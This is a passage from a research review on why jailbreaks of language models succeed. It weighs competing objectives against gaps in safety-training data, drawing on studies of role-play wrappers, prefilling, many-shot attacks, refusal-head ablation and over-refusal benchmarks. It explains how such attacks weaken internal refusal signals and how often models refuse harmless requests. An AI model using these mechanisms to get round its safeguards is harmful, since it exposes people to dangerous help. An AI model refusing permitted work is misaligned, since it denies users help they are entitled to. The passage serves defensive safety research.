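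| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The GRPO run probably covered the same prompts as the other two methods, yet it left the model far less safe than they did. The low refusal rates on harmless prompts suggest that the other methods did not do better simply by refusing more of everything. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the safe written responses, but their tests of the separate components are less clear. Adding those responses to a stripped-down version of Beacon raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Adding the other two components instead, a different reward for harmless prompts and the anchor, raised it just as much.

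The loss function can also matter when the examples stay much the same. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* compared DPO with DOOR. Both methods learn from safe and harmful responses to the same request, but the push towards the safe response fades in DPO and stays at full strength in DOOR. Prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 21.0% of the time after DPO and 5.5% after DOOR, and DOOR also refused fewer harmless prompts. On multi-turn attacks, however, DOOR did only slightly better than DPO on Llama and worse on Gemma-2-2B. DOOR also trains on half-finished harmful answers by design, while the paper tested DPO both with and without them, so part of the difference may come from the data.

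The same paper found that the models most resistant to prefilling were those whose next-token probabilities on malicious requests had moved furthest from the original model's. A KL penalty discourages this movement. The correlation suggests that a model can't become robust to these attacks while staying close to the original model, though it doesn't prove that the distance caused the resistance.

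### When the reward model is the one with the gap

The worked example assumed that the reward model scores answers to the role-play prompt correctly. But a reward model trained only on plain harmful requests may not recognize the same request inside a story, and might score a harmful answer as a good piece of fiction. That would be an ordinary coverage gap in the reward model's training data, and the reductionist could count every such case as support for their view.

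The finished model's behaviour can't show whether this is what went wrong. In the example, the trained model complies with the role-play prompt 87% of the time because the reference model favoured the harmful answer by 1,000 to 1. It would comply just as often if the reference odds were even and the reward model mistakenly favoured the harmful answer by 0.38 points. The two failures have different fixes, a stronger reward in the first case and a more accurate one in the second.

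A developer can tell them apart by measuring each term in the log-odds equation before training the final model. The reward model scores any response, and the reference model gives its probability. If the reward difference on jailbroken prompts is about the same as on plain ones, the reward model has generalized and the failure has another cause. If the difference shrinks or changes sign, the obvious remedy is more preference data on jailbroken prompts.

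### Is too little weight a gap in coverage?

The role-play prompt in the worked example had data coverage, and the objective still favoured answering it. To explain this as a gap, the reductionist has to count a weak reward as one. Harmlessness training would then cover a prompt only when it applied enough pressure to produce a refusal, which is outcome coverage again.

Too little weight and too little coverage also need different fixes. Developers can fix missing coverage by adding examples, but when refusing carries too little weight, adding more of the same prompts doesn't change the optimum, so they have to change the reward, β or the reference model. Under the definitions used here, then, too little weight isn't a gap in coverage. If real models have this fault, the classifying claim is false as a universal statement, and so is the remedial claim in its simple form.

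The reductionist can still defend part of the remedial claim, because developers can change the reference model with data. If they add refusals of role-play requests during instruction tuning, before reinforcement learning begins, the reference model's odds of complying will fall. Reducing those odds from 1,000 to 1 to even would bring compliance in the example down to 0.7% with no change in the reward or the penalty. Data can therefore fix a fault of weight, but only if it shows the model refusals at a stage when no penalty discourages departures from its old preferences. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples met both conditions, which may be part of why so few were enough.

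None of the experiments described here establishes how many real jailbreaks succeed because the KL penalty is weighted too heavily. Su and colleagues changed the penalty but didn't sort their test prompts by coverage, and Chen and colleagues' groups of unsafe responses show a failure to learn rather than an optimum that favours complying. A more decisive study would train a model with a KL penalty on several jailbreak formats and test it on new prompts from the same source. For each prompt, it would record the reference model's log-odds of complying, the reward difference and the trained model's log-odds. If the penalty is the cause, the prompts that still get through should mainly be those on which the reference model was most likely to comply, even among prompts with the same reward difference. Repeating the training with a smaller β should then stop many of those attacks without new examples.

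## Evidence that both pressures are active at once

A model's answers show only the net effect of its tendencies to answer and to refuse, but its internal activations might show each tendency separately. If harmlessness training did not generalize to a jailbreak prompt, the signal that normally leads to a refusal should be absent while the model reads the prompt. If the signal was present but outweighed, researchers should be able to detect it even when the model complies.

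Looking for it requires access to a model's parameters. The evidence therefore comes from open models, nearly all of them small.

### Attention heads, ablation and scaling

As a language model reads a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, known as the token's hidden state. Each layer of the model adds something to that list. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, small components that gather information from the tokens so far. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Each layer also has a component that processes every token separately, and the contributions add up:

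new state = old state + (head 1 + head 2 + … + head 32) + per-token component

The final state of the last token before the reply determines how likely each possible first word is. Each head's output is added to that state, so a researcher can alter one head's output and let the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation sets the output to zero. If the model then refuses less often, the head was helping it to refuse. Scaling multiplies the output by a number w, so w = 5 makes it five times as large and w = 0 is the same as ablation.

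### Heads that favour refusing and heads that favour continuing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, used both methods to study a form of prefilling. They paired each harmful request with a short agreeable opening. The models usually refused when the opening was part of the user's message, but complied much more often when the same words came after the marker that ends the message, as the start of the model's own reply.

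To find the heads behind this difference, Deng and colleagues copied the activations of one head at a time between the two versions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their formula, as written, would give the highest score to heads with no effect, which is presumably a slip but makes the later tests more important. They then ablated each of the ten top-ranked heads. They called a head a safety head if ablating it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if ablating it made the attack succeed less often.

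The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three sets of harmful requests, with three heads changed at a time.

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety heads ablated | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads ablated | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
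| Random heads ablated | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Amplifying the safety heads fivefold stopped nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks on AdvBench. Amplification would have no effect if the heads' output were zero, so they must have been contributing something on most of the prompts that the model had answered. This is what we would expect if a refusal signal was present but too weak to make the model refuse.

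Ablating the continuation heads is a more direct test in one respect, because it removes one contribution without strengthening any other. It stopped 23% to 30% of the successful attacks, depending on the set of requests. Ablating the safety heads provides little evidence about successful attacks, because the additional successes came from prompts the model had previously refused.

The labels make these results look more impressive than they are. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by how ablating them changed attack success, so amplifying them would be expected to change it in the opposite direction. The comparison with random heads shows that the chosen heads matter, but not that one group represents safety and the other a drive to continue text. A head that only helped keep the model's writing coherent would also count as a continuation head, because GPT-4, the judge, counted a response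 as a success only if it gave meaningful harmful help.

The format of the attack is also consistent with the reduction thesis. For the reasons Qi and colleagues gave, the safety data probably contained few refusals that follow an agreeable opening in the model's own reply. A defender of the thesis can therefore attribute every success in the table to a gap in data coverage. But the safety heads were active on these prompts, so some of harmlessness training's effect seems to have carried over to a format it didn't cover. That makes it harder to argue that the gap alone explains the successes.

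The safety heads also do different things in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful. Llama-2 identified 89.0% of AdvBench requests as harmful, which fell to 51.5% with its safety heads ablated and rose to 96.2% with them amplified fivefold. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablation left the rate at 97.1%, but fivefold amplification cut it to 44.6%, apparently because the heads made the model say "no" to any harmful prompt, even when "no" meant that the request was harmless.

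Llama-2's safety heads therefore seem to help it recognize harm, while Qwen2.5's seem to help it refuse. Amplifying these heads made the attack less successful in both models. In Llama-2, this may have worked by improving poor recognition of harm rather than by strengthening a refusal that a competing objective was overriding. The Qwen2.5 result is better evidence for competition because that model's safety heads appear to act on refusal itself.

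More training could still work despite this evidence. Deng and colleagues also built a defence that amplifies both groups of heads in separate runs and uses the difference between the runs to adjust the model's choice of words. On Llama-2, it reduced attack success to 11% on JailbreakBench and 10% on MaliciousInstruct. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced it to 8% and 10%, but harmed general abilities more than the defence did.

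### Recognizing harm without refusing it

The difference between the two models' safety heads fits earlier work by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct at the last token of the user's message and at the last formatting token before the reply. Harmful requests had similar hidden states at the end of the user's message whether or not the model refused them, but by the last formatting token, the requests that resembled one another were those the model refused, including harmless ones.

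Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction from each point by subtracting one group's average state from the other's. Adding the harmfulness direction to the states of harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Since both directions cause refusals, this result alone doesn't show that they represent different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "no" towards "certainly", so it changed the model's judgement of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "no", and seems mainly to have made a negative reply more likely.

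This gives a way to check whether a model recognizes the harm in a jailbroken prompt. Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt at the end of the user's message:

harm score = average over layers of [ cos(state, average harmful state) − cos(state, average harmless state) ]

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means the prompt looks more like a harmful request than a harmless one. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks with a positive score. Templates are fixed texts into which an attacker inserts a request, and persuasion rephrases the request to argue for answering it.

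| Model | Optimized suffix | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Optimized suffixes almost always left the model's recognition of harm intact. Templates did too in the two Llama models, but nearly half of the templates that succeeded on Qwen2 did not. Persuasion often led the model to represent the request as harmless, particularly in Llama-2, so in those cases the model did not recognize the harm and comply anyway. The exact shares depend on the threshold between harmful and harmless, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right threshold.

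Even when a model still recognizes that a request is harmful, that ability may not come from harmlessness training. A base model presumably learns something about which requests are harmful from web text, before anyone trains it to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, yet their harm scores barely changed. A model can evidently recognize harm without having much tendency to refuse, so recognition alone can't show that a tendency to refuse was outweighed.

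The state just before the reply is more relevant, and there successful jailbreaks generally looked like requests that the model accepts. That seems to favour the view that the refusal signal was missing, but a signal that was present and outweighed could produce the same result, because the state is a sum. If some heads contribute 3 units towards refusing and others contribute 5 towards answering, the total is 2 units towards answering, exactly as it would be if the first group contributed nothing and the second contributed 2. The state therefore has the same limitation as the reply itself, because both depend on the difference between the two contributions.

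### What role play does to the signal

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) is the most detailed internal study of role play. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, on the same topic and in the same form. They then put both versions into four role-play wrappers and tested them on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the wrappers, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

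For each group of requests, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless versions from that of the harmful ones. They did this without the wrapper, which gives a reference difference r, and with it, which gives a difference δ. They then measured how much of the reference difference was left:

share retained = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A value of 1 means the wrapper left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of the difference remained along that direction. The table gives the range across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B of values averaged over the later layers, for requests that each model had refused without the wrapper.

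| Where measured | Response with the wrapper | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the request | No refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Start of the reply | No refusal | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Start of the reply | Refusal | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but little of that distinction remained at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, never refused a wrapped request in this test, so it offers no comparison with refusals, but the distinction weakened in the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues also found the pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model, in Qwen3 with reasoning turned on, and in program-generated role-play prompts.

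The signal at the request is strong partly because a token's state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so instructions placed after the request can't change how the model represents it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this. Zhao and colleagues' harm score doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the end of the user's whole message.

The signal was weak but present at the start of the reply. The models refused some wrapped requests even when only about a quarter to two-fifths of the usual difference remained, so a refusal doesn't need the signal at full strength. How much signal is enough may depend on how strongly the rest of the prompt favours answering, as the conflict view predicts. Alternatively, training may have covered some requests more densely, which left them with a stronger signal inside the same wrapper.

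Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing part of the difference back at the start of the reply. With the best setting for each wrapper, Llama-3.1-8B refused every AdvBench request that role play had got it to answer. The results were less consistent elsewhere. In Qwen3, the same kind of edit raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for one wrapper and by 0.2 for another. They also calculated and tested the edits on the same requests.

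These repairs show that the state at the start of the reply controls whether the model refuses, but they don't show that it already tended to refuse, because adding a vector can supply a signal that was missing altogether. Deng and colleagues' scaling is more informative on this point, since it can only enlarge what a head already contributes.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the parts of the wrappers separately. In three of the models, unwrapped requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only a scenario raised this to 19.3%, adding only instructions about the task and the form of the answer raised it to 26.4%, and adding both raised it to 65.8%. If each part had added a fixed amount to the log-odds of complying, the combination would have reached only about 35%, though this is a rough calculation from averages over different models and requests.

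A build-up of pressure could explain the jump. When a model firmly refuses a request, either part alone may not be enough to change the answer, while both together are. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) reports a similar build-up in prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. The attack succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. Safety training meant an attacker needed a longer prompt, but it did not block the attack at every length. A defender of the reduction thesis can reply that combined wrappers and very long prompts are also further from anything in the safety data.

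An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues suggests, but doesn't establish, that the scenario holds back a refusal. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of three heads from the run without it into the run with it. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by at most 0.4 points, although most answers to those were already poor. The model may still have had a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which took effect once the scenario no longer influenced these heads. But the copied outputs came from a run in which the model was more likely to refuse, so they may have carried the refusal signal with them. Ablating the heads would have avoided this problem.

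### Jailbreaks that weaken the safety heads

If jailbreaks worked only by adding pressure to answer, the heads responsible for refusal should contribute as much as ever. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that they contribute less. They scored each head by the size of its output along a refusal direction r:

influence of a head = | output · r | / ‖r‖

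For each of 50 AdvBench requests, researchers picked the eight attention heads with the highest scores in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The total influence of such heads was much lower on jailbroken versions of the requests, made by several automated attacks, than on the plain requests. Different attacks weakened different heads. One type of attack almost eliminated the influence of a head that ranked near the top for every plain request, and increased another head's influence.

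This is evidence against the simplest version of the outweighing story, in which refusal keeps its full strength and something stronger outweighs it. In the earlier notation, these attacks seem to lower s, whether or not they also raise h. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because they tested another type of attack and a reduced contribution can still be large enough for amplification to matter.

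The influence score is also flawed for this purpose because it uses the absolute value of the output. A head that pushes against refusal scores as highly as one that pushes equally hard for it, so a lower total could mean less support for refusing, less opposition to it, or both. A signed score would have distinguished these cases.

Whether a weakened signal counts as a gap in safety training depends on what weakened it. The wrapper may be so unfamiliar that the safety heads don't respond to it, which would be a gap. Or the model may have learned to follow instructions about style or character by reducing whatever interferes, including the heads' contribution to refusal. The second case is still a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it happens before the final contributions add up.

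### A gap between recognition and refusal

The reduction thesis can hold even if models often detect the harm in a jailbroken prompt, because the gap in training may come at a later step. To refuse, a model has to detect that a request is harmful, and that detection has to trigger a refusal. Harmlessness training may have taught the second step only for prompts that look like ordinary requests. If so, detection generalizes to role play but the link from detection to refusal doesn't, and the jailbreak is still a case of mismatched generalization.

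This reply would explain why the signal that Chowdhury and colleagues measured was strong at the request and weak at the start of the model's response, and why fine-tuning could remove refusals while leaving recognition almost unchanged. It would also explain why a model can flag a request as harmful in its written reasoning and then answer it anyway.

Zhao and colleagues found further evidence that the link can be narrow. When they removed the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's message, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3. The requests hadn't changed, and removing the tokens gave the models no added reason to answer. The models had apparently learned to refuse partly in response to tokens present in every training example.

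The scaling results are harder for this reply to explain. If nothing linked recognition to refusal on a jailbroken prompt, researchers would have no refusal signal to amplify. A defender can plausibly say that the link was weak rather than missing, but a weak link overridden by a strong pull toward compliance is also what proponents of the competing-objectives explanation mean when they say refusal was outweighed.

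The defender also can't call it a gap every time a model recognizes a harmful request but doesn't refuse it, since that would fall back on outcome coverage. To make a claim about data coverage, they have to say which examples were missing, such as refusals of harmful requests in role play. The claim then fails if a model trained on plenty of those examples still recognizes such requests as harmful but doesn't refuse them.

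### Telling a missing link from an outweighed refusal

The most useful test would be to take a successful jailbreak and remove the pressure to answer without adding any support for refusing. If the model then refuses, it already had a tendency to refuse that something else was suppressing. If its answer is evasive, confused or still harmful, there is less reason to think it had that tendency.

A second comparison would use a wrapper that is just as unfamiliar but gives the model no particular reason to comply, much like the greeting that Wei and colleagues used as a control. The accounts make different predictions:

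| Account | Support for refusing on the jailbroken prompt | After removing the pressure to answer | With the neutral wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is missing | Close to zero | Few refusals | The model answers |
| Refusal is outweighed | About as strong as on a plain request | Refusals return | The model refuses |
| Pressure weakens the refusal signal | Weaker as the pressure grows | Refusals return if the removal comes early enough | The model refuses |

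Researchers would need to choose the attention heads without looking at attack success. They could use plain harmful requests to identify heads that support refusing, and harmless requests to identify heads that support answering. They should then test only jailbreaks that had worked, and count explicit refusals separately from broken text. Deng and colleagues' ablation of continuation heads is the closest existing result, but they selected those heads because ablating them reduced attack success, and they did not report how many of the failed attacks ended in a refusal.

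Even a clear result would not settle how to classify a jailbreak if nobody knew what was in the safety data, because the pressure to answer can outweigh a refusal even on a prompt that training never covered. The test therefore needs a model trained to refuse requests in the same jailbreak wrapper, with new requests held back for measurement. If some of the new requests still got harmful answers, and removing the pressure to answer restored the refusals, a defender of the safety-gap explanation could no longer blame missing examples at either step.

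## Conflicts inside the training distribution

A jailbreak that worked on prompts like those in the harmlessness training data would refute the thesis that jailbreaks blamed on competing objectives are really gaps in safety training. Some researchers think such jailbreaks exist, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on ordinary requests as well as on unfamiliar ones. The easiest way to reach this conclusion is to define the terms so that it follows.

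### Conflict as an overlap in the data

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González and colleagues treat all the pretraining text as one large region and score each piece of text from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. The preference data occupies part of this region, and some of its responses count as helpful, some as harmful and some as both. Competing objectives is the area where responses count as both, and mismatched generalization is the part of the region that the preference data never reached. Since the overlap lies inside the preference data, a single jailbreak there would refute the thesis that jailbreaks blamed on competing objectives are all gaps in safety training.

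The definitions don't show that objectives ever conflict inside the training distribution. Their example of competing objectives is a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question. That example falls inside the distribution only if the preference data contained harmful requests disguised this way, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

The regions also consist of responses, whereas an attacker chooses a prompt. Suppose a model explains how to commit a crime as part of a story. The explanation may closely resemble responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful, even though no training prompt asked for a similar story. This case is inside the preference data only if it is classified by its response rather than its prompt. Classifying by response would even put some encoded requests inside, if the model answered them in plain English.

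Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful set that contain too few training examples. Requests in the overlap, which are both useful and dangerous, may well be rarer in the data than plainly harmful ones, so a jailbreak there could succeed because of the conflict or because there were too few examples. The researchers classify published attacks without testing which of these causes was at work, so they assume the distinction rather than demonstrate it. Evidence for conflicts inside the training distribution therefore has to come from prompts that developers are likely to have trained on.

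### The trade-off on ordinary requests

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance on the other kind. This could reflect a conflict between the two goals or a gap in coverage, since each model had seen only one kind of data. The chat models they trained on both kinds are better evidence of a conflict. Many of the early ones gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help.

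Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful requests just by recognizing and declining them, which is easier to learn than giving good answers. The labels made this worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but not what an excellent response to a harmful request would look like, which might be to explain the problem and try to talk the user out of the plan. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly corrected the imbalance.

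The trade-off was also smaller in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this ability could matter. Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses those above a cutoff. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance d apart. If the model is to answer only 1% of the harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it refuses is

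over-refusal = 1 − Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 2, the model refuses 63% of harmless requests, and with d = 4 it refuses 5%. The two goals conflict severely in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

This fits the reduction thesis, since better training could remove much of the conflict by moving the curves apart. But it can't remove all of it. If a student and a criminal send exactly the same words, and the model has no other information about them, it can't tell them apart, so the developer has to choose one response for both.

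### What benchmarks of over-refusal measure

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) summarizes two general benchmarks of over-refusal. XSTest, which has 250 hand-written safe prompts, showed that models refuse clearly safe requests worded like unsafe ones. OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, showed across 32 models that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

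Their own benchmark covers only biology. In May 2026 they gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The target protein came from humans in the first version, from a dangerous pathogen in the second, and from a toxin or an organism under especially tight controls in the third. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95% on identical prompts.

Refusing more often didn't make a model better at telling the risky version of a prompt from the harmless one. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. The tradeoff between refusing harmless prompts and answering risky ones is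 evidently not fixed.

These figures are weak evidence about training, though. In a small follow-up test, Weidener and colleagues varied each model's standing instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals come more from Anthropic's service than from the models themselves. A filter in front of a model can refuse a harmless request without any conflict between the model's objectives. The benchmark also grades risk by the source of the protein rather than by what an answer would enable someone to do, so refusing a version it grades as risky isn't always right.

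The rates may also change quickly. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, has 398 prompts that models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. It retested four leading models in July 2026 to measure how their behaviour had drifted since May.

Training a model against over-refusal can make jailbreaks easier, because rewarding it for answering harmless requests may also lead it to answer harmful ones disguised as harmless. For example, consistency training stopped most attacks on Gemini but also made it refuse more harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Training it to answer those prompts again could bring back some of the attacks.

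### Plain requests that GPT-4 answered

A more direct counterexample would be a model answering a plain harmful request that it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested 32 requests unmodified. GPT-4 answered one, refused 30 and gave one unclear response, while Claude v1.3 answered none.

One answer shows very little, because with so few prompts, the true rate at which GPT-4 answers them could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. Half of the prompts came from Anthropic's records, so OpenAI may never have trained GPT-4 on anything close to the one it answered. The larger held-out set can't provide a better estimate, because it excluded every prompt that either model would answer.

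This result is useful mainly as a baseline, because an unmodified request isn't a jailbreak. Any conflict between the objectives on plain harmful requests seldom led this model to give a harmful answer.

### From refusals to safe completions

Conflicts are harder to avoid on dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A question about how attackers exploit a software flaw could come from a security engineer or a thief. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can go wrong with two requests for the same technical information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and flatly refused the one that sounded more malicious.

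Training that accepts only full compliance or refusal encourages this kind of jump. Suppose trainers would judge a prompt harmful with probability q, and the model gets a reward of 1 for the response they judge right and 0 otherwise. The average reward is q for refusing and 1 − q for complying. The better choice switches from compliance to refusal as q passes one half, so a slight change of wording near that point can reverse the response.

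OpenAI replaced this with safe-completion training, which judges the response instead of the user's intent. The reward is

r = h × s

where s is the response's safety and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0 and a fully compliant response has s = 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The scores in this table are invented to show how the reward works.

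| Response to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full answer with a slight violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overview that leaves out the dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The model now has better options than full compliance or refusal, but the conflict has moved from whether to answer to how much to say. Yuan and colleagues say they want the model to be as helpful as possible within the policy's limits, but multiplying helpfulness and safety scores doesn't enforce those limits. In the table, enough extra helpfulness makes up for a slight violation, and an unexplained refusal earns no more than a dangerous answer.

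OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits responses that would make harm materially easier, but allows general information that wouldn't. The model should still refuse if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

### What the change in reward achieved

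Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They trained one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses to a sample of prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse.

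The gains were larger between two released models, although these differed in much more than safety training. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled comparison is one of the closest available tests of changing the objective while keeping coverage the same. If missing prompts explained every unsafe answer, changing the reward should have made no difference. But the example responses in the supervised stage changed too. The refusal version taught the model to comply or refuse, while the new version also taught it to answer partially or redirect. The new model may therefore have learned from better examples as well as a better reward. The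 experiment is evidence that training on similar prompts can go well or badly depending on what developers reward, but it tested only ordinary requests, so it doesn't show that any jailbreak worked because of the old reward.

Dual-use requests remain difficult for newer models. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They paraphrased each dual-use prompt four times and sent all five wordings to 20 models. On average, the responses were all safe for 53.24% of the sets, all unsafe for 21.39%, and mixed for 25.37%.

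Wording may not explain all the mixed results. Most of the models sampled tokens with some randomness, so repeating the same prompt could also have produced both safe and unsafe responses. A model with a 90% chance of responding safely to each wording would give at least one unsafe response among five responses about 41% of the time. The prompts were also synthetic, and another model graded the responses.

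Uppaal and colleagues found that keeping an answer general doesn't reliably make it safe. The grader judged 58.14% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers and 18.65% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may give general answers mostly to the riskier requests, so these results don't show that adding detail makes an answer safer. They do suggest that removing step-by-step instructions isn't enough, and that a model needs to judge which information is dangerous.

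### Millière's argument about weighing norms

Millière thinks current training can't teach models to weigh conflicting norms. In his account, two norms conflict when someone can't follow both. People usually resolve such conflicts by considering how much each norm matters in the circumstances. In an example he takes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, a duty to keep a promise normally gives way to a duty to prevent a serious accident. Likewise, whether a model should help with a sensitive request depends on how useful the answer would be, how much harm it could do, and whether the user could meet the same need in a safer way.

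He argues that preference training gives a model dispositions to respond in certain ways to particular kinds of prompt. A model trained to refuse questions about building a bomb will probably refuse similar questions about a missile, so the dispositions generalize to some extent. But if a prompt triggers both a disposition to help and a disposition to refuse, the stronger one determines the response, and no process in the model evaluates whether it should.

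The two kinds of attack in this category support the conflict explanation to different degrees. Some force a trade-off, because refusing would have a real downside. Others describe a situation in which the usual rules supposedly don't apply, so the model never treats harmlessness as relevant. When the second kind succeeds, the model has failed to detect a conflict, which is easier to describe as a gap in what it learned than as one objective outweighing another.

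Millière acknowledges that humans also fall for this sort of manipulation, but he replies that they do so mainly when they fail to deliberate, and that people trained to handle sensitive information are hard to deceive. Defences that act on a model's internal activations can make attacks harder, but he argues that attackers can get around them and that they greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. He also grants that some attacks don't exploit conflicts, though he thinks those are generally easier to stop.

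His argument doesn't show that conflicts cause jailbreaks inside the training distribution, because he places these failures "in out-of-distribution contexts". A reductionist can therefore accept that the conflict is real and still say it leads to harmful answers only where harmlessness training left a gap.

His point about weighing can still hold if the training data lacks only certain combinations of familiar considerations. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no considerations, such as whether the user has named a victim, can affect whether a model should answer. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or more than a million, so a developer could include every consideration thousands of times and still leave out most combinations. A model that had learned a separate response for each kind of prompt would need examples of a new combination, while one that had learned to weigh the considerations would not.

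A model that fails on a new combination has still failed to generalize, so the reductionist can still say that every conflict case is also a gap case. It is harder to defend the claim that filling the gaps is the remedy, because developers would have to change what the model learns from the examples rather than just keep adding combinations.

### Models that reason before they answer

If models fail because they don't deliberate, those that write out their reasoning before answering should do better. Millière tested DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, on attacks that exploit conflicts. Some of its reasoning traces included a safety concern, but R1 still gave a harmful answer. He concludes that these expressions of concern had little effect on what the model did. Even when R1 refused a request, its trace could reveal the information that the refusal was meant to withhold.

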